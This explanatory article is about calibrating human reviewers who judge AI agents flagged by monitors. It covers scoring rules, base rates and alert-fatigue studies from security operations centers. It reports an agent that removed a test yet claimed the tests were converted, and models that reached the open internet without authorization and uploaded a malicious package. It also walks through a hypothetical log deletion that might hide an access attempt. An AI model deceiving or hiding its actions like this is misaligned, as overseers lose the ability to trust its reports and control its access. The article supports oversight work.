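# Calibration training for people who review AI behavior

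## What reviewers of AI behavior are asked to decide

Calibration training teaches people to attach probabilities to their judgments so that the numbers match what happens. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. This training might help people supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, mostly on their own. Companies that run many agents use a second AI system to monitor them. The monitor scores or blocks what the agents do and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who usually flags a case as suspicious or lets it pass. The reviewer could instead report a probability, such as a 3% chance that the agent deliberately broke a rule. It is still mostly an open question whether people can learn to give such probabilities and whether the probabilities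 could be trusted. Few studies have looked at reviewers of AI agents directly, and much of the evidence comes from computer security, searches for rare targets and general experiments on calibration.

### A deleted log file

Suppose a company has a coding agent fix a bug that makes a payment service crash at night. The agent finds the fault, changes a few lines of code, runs the tests and, at some point, deletes a log file. It would have used the same command whether its reason was innocent or not. The disk may have been nearly full, or an empty log may have made it easier to see whether the crash came back. But the file may also have held a record of the agent's earlier attempt to open a database it had no permission to read, and the agent may have deleted the file to hide that attempt.

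The AI monitor reads the session transcript and flags the deletion. A reviewer then opens the transcript, perhaps looks for a backup of the log, and writes a report. Somebody uses that report to decide whether to close the case or start an investigation and, in a serious case, whether to suspend the agent.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, describes a real case much like this. An agent was asked to update a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. It failed to convert one test and removed it. The agent mentioned the removal in its written reasoning, but reported in its summary for the user, with a check mark, that the integration tests were converted. The reasoning leaves little doubt that the agent knew the test was missing. It doesn't settle whether the summary was deceptive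 or careless, so a reviewer has to judge.

Suppose the reviewer of the log file can only flag a case or pass it. The reviewer thinks the deletion was almost certainly housekeeping and would put the chance of a cover-up at 3%. In the next case, an agent deleted a log a minute after the system refused it access to a database, and the reviewer would put the chance at 40%. A cautious reviewer would flag both cases, and a relaxed one would pass both. Either way, the person who receives the report can't tell which case to open first.

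The buttons also hide why reviewers disagree. Two people may read the same transcript and both put the chance of a violation at 10%, yet one flags anything above 5% and the other flags nothing below 20%. They agree about the evidence but use different thresholds, and the right threshold depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting. An organization may prefer to set that threshold itself, which it can do only if reviewers report how likely they think a violation is. Reviewers lose out too, because if a case they passed later proves to be a real violation, the record does not show whether they had been nearly certain or had wavered.

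Some AI monitors already report more than a flag. The language model that judged Zhang's transcripts gave a yes or no for each behavior, and could also mark a case as a "tough call" or as severe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude assesses each of its own conversations for misuse by the user and attaches a priority score for human review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method that ranks a monitor's alarms for people to review in order. A ranking helps someone with two hundred open cases, but it does not show whether the top case has a 60% or a 2% chance of being real. A priority score may also combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

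### A probability of what

A suspicion probability is the reviewer's stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a case is a defined kind of violation. The definition matters. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reports on four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the open internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. One of the models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language.

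For the same transcript, a reviewer should have put the chance that the model reached outside systems without authorization at nearly 100%, but the chance that it knowingly broke out of its test far lower. If an organization asks only how suspicious a case is, some reviewers will answer one of these questions and some the other, and no training can make their numbers comparable. Zhang's study addressed this with a written rule that counted a case as severe if the misbehavior had serious consequences or was flagrant, meaning blatant and persistent or accompanied by signs of malicious intent. The rule makes verdicts more consistent, but a probability of "severe" could still refer to either of two rather different things, serious consequences or flagrant misbehavior.

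Once the violation is defined, the reviewer has to decide from uncertain evidence whether it is present, a task psychologists call signal detection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, describes monitoring in these terms. People who oversee an AI system collect cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in, which includes flagging a case or escalating it to someone else.

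They name three preconditions, and each can fail in the log file case. The relevant cue has to be available, and it isn't if the company stored the agent's commands but not the file's contents. The reviewer has to detect the cue, but may overlook a refused database request two hundred steps before the deletion. The reviewer then has to interpret the cue correctly. A reviewer who doesn't know that this company's agents clear old logs every day will think the deletion is more unusual than it is.

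Calibration training mainly affects how reviewers interpret evidence. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs, judgmental biases and the perceived consequences of errors among the factors that distort interpretation, and they list training, clear standards and feedback on past outcomes among the remedies. Training can't recover evidence that is missing because nobody saved a log. A flag or a pass doesn't show how much evidence the reviewer had, but a reviewer who reports probabilities can reflect missing evidence by staying close to the usual rate of violations when the transcript gives no reason to move away from it.

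### Calibration and discrimination

That usual rate is the base rate, the share of all reviewed cases that are real violations. Calibration alone doesn't make a reviewer useful, because a reviewer can be perfectly calibrated by reporting the base rate for every case. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a violation, and a reviewer gives every case a 0.1% chance of being one without opening a single transcript. Over a long run that number is exactly right, but it doesn't help anyone tell the worst case of the year from a spelling correction, since both get 0.1%.

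This reviewer lacks discrimination, the ability to give real violations higher probabilities than innocent cases. A reviewer can also have discrimination without calibration. Suppose a colleague gives 90% to every real violation and 60% to every innocent case. Anyone who works down the colleague's list from the highest probability will find all the violations first, but a manager who investigates everything above 50% will investigate every innocent case too. The colleague's numbers are much easier to correct than the first reviewer's, because a formula that maps 60% to nearly zero would fix them, while no formula can separate cases that the first reviewer didn't distinguish.

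*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses two models that estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had compared on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models scored 0.771 and 0.776, practically the same, on a common measure of discrimination: the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. The first model was well calibrated, but the second overstated the risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206. A review team whose members overstate their suspicions would likewise face far more cases than its threshold was meant to produce, even if every member ranked cases well.

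Van Calster and colleagues also explain that such errors can arise because a model developed where a disease is common tends to overstate the risk where the disease is rare. They write about statistical models and don't show that people carry a base rate from one setting to another in the same way. But the possibility matters for reviewers, because practice exercises are likely to contain many more violations than an ordinary working day.

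### Why most flagged cases are innocent

A flag on a real violation is a hit, and a flag on an innocent case is a false alarm. A pass on a real violation is a miss. The hit rate is the share of real violations that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases they flag.

If a monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and one case in 1,000 is a violation, 10,000 cases divide as follows.

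| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent cases | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All cases | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Nine of the 509 flagged cases, or about 1.8%, are real violations. The flag is informative, since a flagged case is eighteen times as likely to be a violation as a case picked at random. But a reviewer who knows only that the monitor flagged a case, and reports a 50% chance of a violation, is badly overconfident.

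Detecting more violations hardly changes this. If the monitor caught all ten, the share of flagged cases that are real violations would rise to 2%. If it kept its hit rate and cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, the share would rise to about 15%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate when judging such cases intuitively. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

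Axelsson's main example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives about 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one innocent event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are real. If it catches both but raises a false alarm on one innocent event in 1,000, it produces about a hundred false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected that operators would have stopped caring about alarms by that point, an effect security teams now know well.

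The term "false alarm rate" can mislead. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that security researchers use it for several different quantities. Some mean the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm, which is the sense used above and is 5% for the monitor in the table. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 98% for the same monitor.

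Test results need the same care, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of real cases than ordinary traffic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) measured how well AI monitors detect decisions by an agent that its user should hear about. Across three models and three benchmarks, monitors working from the raw record caught between 46% and 90% of such decisions, with false alarm rates between 22% and 88%. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna had a hit rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of 28%. Half of the test cases contained such a decision, so about 70% of its alerts were correct. If only one case in 1,000 contained one, the same two rates would make about 0.2% of its alerts correct. Such decisions are surely more common than that, but the share of correct alerts in a balanced test is still a poor guide to the share a reviewer will see in ordinary traffic.

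The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer's own flags. In the example, the reviewer starts with the 509 cases that the monitor flagged. If the reviewer has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, and makes mistakes independently of the monitor (a generous assumption when both read the same transcript), the reviewer will flag about eight of the nine real cases and 25 of the 500 innocent ones. After two rounds of competent checking, a flagged case has roughly a one-in-four chance of being a violation. The word "suspicious" can describe a 25% chance or a 95% chance, but whoever decides what to do with the agent might act very differently in each case.

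### How rare violations are in practice

The true base rate in AI review is hard to determine. Zhang's study covered 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, but in none of the 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own traffic. A reviewer moving from the first collection to the second would have to lower nearly every probability, even for transcripts that look alike. The 1.9% figure also depends on the verdicts of an imperfect judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions as severe, those errors would account for about half of it, so Zhang took particular care to avoid them.

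Reviewers inside AI companies see far fewer cases. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), an AI monitor at OpenAI reads the company's own coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end and assigns suspicious ones a category and a severity level. In five months, it processed tens of millions of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000, fewer than one in 10,000, reached the moderate level and went to people for review. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

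These figures describe the workload, but they don't include how many of the 1,000 alerts were real violations. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how many violations the monitor missed, so the base rate is unknown. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, which is somewhat reassuring. But employees report only what they happen to notice, and both they and the monitor would miss a well-hidden violation.

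The mix of cases that reaches a reviewer also changes whenever the automated screening changes. By October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers ahead of any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. If real violations are a small share of the cases, a new layer that removes half of the false alarms and few of the real violations nearly doubles that share. A reviewer whose estimates were accurate the month before is then underconfident, even though the agents have not changed.

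Anthropic's search for the four internet incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A detector with a false alarm rate of one in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms, compared with four real cases. One of the four dated from January and, as Stan reports, was discovered only in August. A reviewer who had passed that transcript in February would have had good reason to think the decision was correct until then.

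## How a reviewer's probabilities are scored

A single case cannot show that a probability was wrong. If a reviewer gives a transcript a 3% chance of being a violation and it turns out to be one, the reviewer may have misread it, or it may be one of the 3 in 100 such transcripts that would be violations if the estimate were right. Only a long record of cases with known answers can distinguish between these explanations. A scoring rule turns that record into a number that trainers can show to reviewers and organizations can use to compare them.

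### The Brier score and its parts

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the stated probability of a violation, and y is 1 for a violation and 0 for an innocent case. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 10% adds 0.01 to the sum if the case is innocent and 0.81 if it is a violation.

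Suppose a reviewer judges ten practice cases, three of them violations, and uses only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Cases | Violations | Observed share | Sum of squared errors | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
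| All | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.135 |

The squared errors add up to 0.96, so the Brier score is 0.096. A reviewer who gave every case the base rate of 30% would score 0.21. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives a very similar example, with ten forecasts of rain and three occasions when it fell. The forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30%. These scores are twice what the formula used here would give, because Brier's original formula counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. Some fields still use that version, which runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

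The last two columns come from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each row, averaged over all cases. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each row's observed share and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. It measures discrimination, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, point out that the person judging cannot control this part. For the ten cases, the formula gives 0.021 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.096, as expected.

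Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the reliability term more intuitively, as the improvement that perfect recalibration would have brought on the same cases. Replacing the reviewer's three probabilities with the observed shares of 0%, 25% and 100% would lower the Brier score from 0.096 to 0.075, so the reliability term is 0.021. But the 100% share comes from only two cases, too few to justify telling this reviewer to say 100% in future. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split overstates what recalibration could achieve when it is calculated from a sample.

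### Why an honest answer gets the best expected score

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". A scoring rule like this is called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which people get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Suppose a reviewer believes that the chance of a violation is q, but states p. The reviewer then expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and a penalty of p² with probability 1 − q:

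Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the probability the reviewer reports. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reviewers get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, rather than the squared difference. A reviewer who believed a violation was 40% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 40%, but only 0.40 for reporting 0%. Under that rule, reviewers would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0% whenever they thought a violation less likely than not, which is nearly always the case in AI review.

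The proof also shows that the Brier score rewards honesty about small probabilities only slightly. A reviewer who believes 3% but says 0% worsens their expected score by only 0.03², or 0.0009. The proof doesn't establish whether people respond to such a small reward when their pay depends on the score.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is also strictly proper. In the form where lower is better, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what happened. If a case turns out to be a violation, a reviewer who said 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, one who said 1% gets 4.6, and one who said 0.1% gets 6.9. A reviewer who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when it is important to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

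The choice between the two scores is disputed. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) compares constant forecasts of 0% and 1 in 400 for an event that happens once in 1,000 times. Jewson regards the 0% forecast as a failure and the other as a reasonable attempt, yet the 0% forecast gets the better expected Brier score because it is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

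Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, found the same pattern but drew a milder conclusion. They suggest using the log score when a forecast triggers an alarm and misplaced certainty could lead to deaths, and the Brier score when overconfidence is less dangerous. Reviewing AI agents for rare but serious violations is closer to the first situation.

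Gneiting and Raftery's analysis supports that choice. A proper score for yes-or-no events is in effect a weighted sum, across all possible decision thresholds, of the losses from acting on the probabilities. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. If an organization investigates every case above 1%, the log score puts more weight than the Brier score on the range where the organization makes its decisions.

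A few cases can dominate the log score. A single answer of 0% on a real violation receives an infinite penalty, which outweighs any number of good judgments, even if the reviewer only meant "very unlikely" or the answer key was wrong. Organizations can avoid infinite penalties by setting a lowest permitted answer, such as 0.01%, but the results then depend partly on where they set it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. An organization should therefore choose its score before it sees the results.

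### Sensitivity and response bias

Reviewers who only flag or pass cases don't state probabilities, so neither score is much use for assessing them. Signal detection theory offers measures that need only a hit rate and a false alarm rate. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression, and that violations give stronger impressions on average than other cases, though the strengths overlap. The reviewer flags a case when the impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion.

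In the standard version, impressions from innocent cases and from violations follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

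The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell violations from innocent cases. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

A reviewer who flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent cases has a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.18. A colleague who flags 73% of violations and 1% of innocent cases also has a d′ of 2.9, but a c of 0.86. The equal d′ means they are equally good at telling the cases apart, and the higher c means the colleague wants more evidence before flagging. Among 10,000 cases with ten violations, the first reviewer would raise about 500 false alarms and the colleague about 100, but the colleague would miss roughly two more violations.

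A strict criterion can be appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to design a commercial test for people who check an AI assistant's work. It also gives the formula for the best criterion, which depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and both errors are equally serious, a reviewer should flag a case only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a violation as from an innocent case. If a miss is a hundred times as serious as a false alarm, the evidence only needs to be about ten times as likely.

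d′ is also very imprecise when there are few violations. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, d′ could then be anywhere from below 2 to above 4. If the reviewer catches all ten, z(H) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the violations, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

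### From a single flag to a whole curve

A reviewer who only flags or passes cases has one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Predicting how those rates would change if the reviewer became stricter requires the assumption about bell curves. If the reviewer gives probabilities instead, an analyst can apply any threshold to them afterwards and calculate both rates directly.

If the organization acted on every one of the ten practice cases rated 80% or above, it would catch two of the three violations and raise no false alarms. At 40% or above, it would catch all three and raise false alarms on three of the seven innocent cases. At 10% or above, it would act on all ten cases. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Graded reports trace the whole curve instead of the single point that a flag gives.

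For a reviewer, the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random violation received a higher probability than a random innocent case, with ties counted as half. The two heart disease models described earlier were practically equal on this measure. The practice cases form 21 pairs of a violation and an innocent case. The violation has the higher probability in 18 pairs and the same probability in three, so the AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

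AUROC depends only on how the reviewer's probabilities rank the cases, so it can't reveal miscalibration. If the reviewer divided every probability by ten, the AUROC would stay the same.

### What rarity does to the scores

Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 10,000 cases, ten of which are violations. The constant reviewer gives every case a 0.1% probability of being a violation. The selective reviewer gives 30% to twenty cases, six of which are violations, and 0.04% to the other 9,980, which contain the remaining four. Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated. The rounding reviewer gives the same probabilities as the selective reviewer, but with 0% in place of 0.04%.

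| | Constant | Selective | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00082 | 0.00082 |
| Brier skill relative to the base rate | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Log score | 0.0079 | 0.0048 | infinite |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The constant reviewer has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent, but detects nothing. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rare events barely change the score, so naive systems can score well. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a low Brier score doesn't necessarily mean good calibration either. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that overstated the risk by ten percentage points scored 0.064 for one group of patients, while perfect predictions scored 0.168 for another group whose outcomes were harder to predict. Because the score also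 depends on how predictable the outcomes are, organizations shouldn't compare the Brier scores of reviewers who handle different kinds of cases.

A skill score makes the figure easier to read. It is one minus the ratio of the reviewer's score to the score of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. A difference in the fourth decimal place can then appear as 18%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper, although the gain from reporting probabilities other than one's true beliefs becomes negligible over many cases. An organization can avoid the problem by fixing the reference in advance from earlier data.

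The base rate may also be too easy to beat. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever prediction would be available without them. For a reviewer, that could be a probability calculated from the AI monitor's score. If the comparison is only with the base rate, a reviewer who merely repeats a good monitor's output will appear skilled.

AUROC shows that the constant reviewer is useless, but it can make other reviewers look better than they are, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.98, even though fewer than 2% of its flags were real. Reporting the hit rate at a false alarm rate the organization can handle is more informative. For example, the selective reviewer catches six of the ten violations with only 14 false alarms.

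Of the measures in the table, only the log score separates the selective reviewer from the rounding reviewer. That difference nearly disappears if the organization allows no answer below 0.01%, because the rounding reviewer's log score is then 0.0050. Checking calibration directly within the lowest band of probabilities still reveals the error. If 0.01% were right, the 9,980 cases would contain about one violation, but they contained four.

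*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that selecting or weighting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. If an organization scores only the cases that turned out to be violations, because those are the ones that matter to it, a reviewer who calls everything a violation will look best. Grouping cases by the probability the reviewer stated doesn't cause this problem, so checks within probability bands are legitimate.

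For rare violations, the most useful measures are skill relative to a sensible reference, the log score, and calibration within the low probability bands. All of them need very many cases with known answers.

### How many known answers a check needs

Suppose an organization wants to check that a reviewer's "1%" means 1%, to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is

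n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the probability and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.01 and m = 0.005, n is 1,521. The organization would need about 1,500 cases that the reviewer had marked 1%, each with a known answer, and would expect about 15 of them to be violations.

Even 1,521 cases are slightly too few, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that Serafini and colleagues warn is unreliable near zero. If 15 of those cases are violations, the exact interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%. Smaller probabilities also take many more cases to check. By the same formula, checking "10%" to within five points takes about 140 cases, while checking "0.1%" to within 0.05 points takes more than 15,000.

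Choosing between two reviewers is no easier. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 cases would be enough to tell a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.033% when 0.1% was correct. The data favored the correct forecast only 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. Nearly all the other times, the result was inconclusive.

Even a record with no violations puts an upper limit on the true rate. Peh and colleagues cite the rule that if none of n cases is a violation, the true rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If a reviewer gives each of 1,000 cases a 0.1% probability of being a violation and none proves to be one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases without a violation.

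## Alert fatigue in security operations centers

Few people have reviewed AI agents for long, but security analysts have been checking automated alarms for more than two decades. They work in security operations centers (SOCs), teams that watch an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Software flags a small share of a huge number of events, an analyst decides whether each flagged event matters, and a colleague or customer acts on the analyst's report. AI review follows the same steps, which makes SOCs its closest large-scale precedent. But the SOC evidence concerns network logs and mostly human attackers, so its relevance to AI agents is inferred from the similar workflow.

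### From detection rule to escalation

The work starts with a detection rule, a standing query that software runs against every new log record. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for the Windows program certutil running with its "encode" option. Attackers can use this option to smuggle data out, but it also has ordinary uses. The rule doesn't distinguish between these uses, so every matching record raises an alert.

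According to *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), first-line analysts, known as Tier 1, usually watch alerts in real time, do the initial investigation and escalate whatever exceeds their skill or authority. Tier 2 analysts then work out which systems an attack has affected, and may block the activity, deactivate an account or escalate again. The Tier 1 analyst's decision to escalate or close an alert is much like an AI reviewer's decision to flag or pass a case.

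### What one center's alerts turned out to be

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzes 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. The center's network monitor raised the alerts between 2018 and 2022, and the paper compares them with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks.

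From December 2020 to July 2022, the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system dealt with 45% of them by blocking the addresses involved, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine members of the team had done nothing but read those alerts for eight hours every day, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. Some alerts, such as notices that logging had failed, needed no judgment, but the rest were still far too many to investigate properly.

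Yang and colleagues worked with two of the center's analysts to trace the causes of the alerts from this later period.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports an event for which the organization has a legitimate explanation. For example, security firms that the center had hired to test its defenses set off 2.7 million alerts. The center's own staff could not always recognize such activity. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member had set up to test the blocking system without documenting it.

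All 1,114 alerts in the top row came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other computers. The first alert came two minutes after the break-in, and an analyst recognized the attack nearly three and a half hours later. If each alert is counted as a case, about one in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack. Without that one break-in, the figure would be about one in 1.1 million. An organization that reviews AI agents also has to choose what to count as a case, because the base rate per action can be very different from the base rate per session.

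The alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The center learned of those four from account owners or other sources. In each case, the attacker had taken over a valid account, and an attacker's login is hard to distinguish from the owner logging in from abroad. A misbehaving AI agent can be hard to detect for a similar reason, since it acts with permissions that the company gave it.

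A high share of alerts can be false even on networks where attacks are common. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking contest designed to test detection tools. For three of the teams, 68% to 95% of the alerts from one tool on its default settings were false.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The figure in the title comes from an interviewee, who added that analysts still had to look at every alarm. One survey respondent estimated that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, but another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

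In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" for two different problems. Sometimes the tool misidentifies what happened. One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. Other times the tool correctly detects a risk that the organization has accepted, such as knowingly running an outdated version of Java. These alarms are called benign triggers, and Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts attributed most of their false positives to them.

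The difference matters for AI review because better detection can't remove benign triggers. A monitor that reports every routine log deletion is working correctly, and only a reviewer who knows the routine can dismiss its alerts. Outside reviewers may lack that knowledge. One analyst whose SOC served government customers said some network diagrams were classified and analysts would never see them.

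An earlier finding by Kokulu and colleagues seems to contradict these complaints. Of the 18 SOC employees they interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major problem. One of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers disagreed. Interviewees complained far more often that they could not see enough of the network they were defending.

Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain this contradiction. If analysts regard a benign trigger as a correct alert, they won't call it a false positive, however many they receive. Yang's figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system reports as malicious, which could include benign triggers. Their interviewees also adjusted their tools whenever false positives appeared, so some may already have fixed the worst cases. Both teams recruited largely through existing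 contacts, and neither sample can show how common either view is.

### Experiments with different shares of false alarms

In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) tested whether false alarms make analysts worse at their work, which interviews can't establish. They built a simulated alert system with 73 alarms modeled on real ones from their university. In each, a user seemed to have logged in from two cities without enough time to travel between them. Thirty alarms deserved investigation, and the other 43 had innocent explanations, such as a private network connection that disguised the user's location.

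*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes a study in which 51 people, recruited mainly from university computing programs, each judged 50 alarms from an intrusion detection system. They chose whether to escalate each alarm and rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. One group saw 25 false alarms and the other saw 43. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

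| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Minutes taken (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Layman and Roden conclude that a system with fewer false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate, because more of their escalations would be correct as a share of the total. But the difference in base rates can explain that result even if analysts' judgment stays the same. Their averages imply that participants in the 50% group escalated about 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones. At those rates, someone with seven real alarms and 43 false ones would escalate five or six real alarms and 12 false ones, so about 31% of the escalations would be real, close to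 the observed median of 33%. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) also concluded that the share of false alarms did not seem to affect how well people dismissed them, although some of the thesis's other figures conflict with the published paper.

Participants in the 86% group took about 40% longer, perhaps because they had come to distrust the system and checked each alarm more carefully. It may also take longer to rule out an attack than to recognize one, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

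The equal confidence ratings are consistent with the equal shares of correct decisions, but they are weak evidence about calibration. A participant who was sure that an alarm was innocent and one who was sure that it was an attack would both choose 5, so a rating must be combined with the decision to give a suspicion probability. Ratings on a five-point scale without percentages also can't be checked against outcomes.

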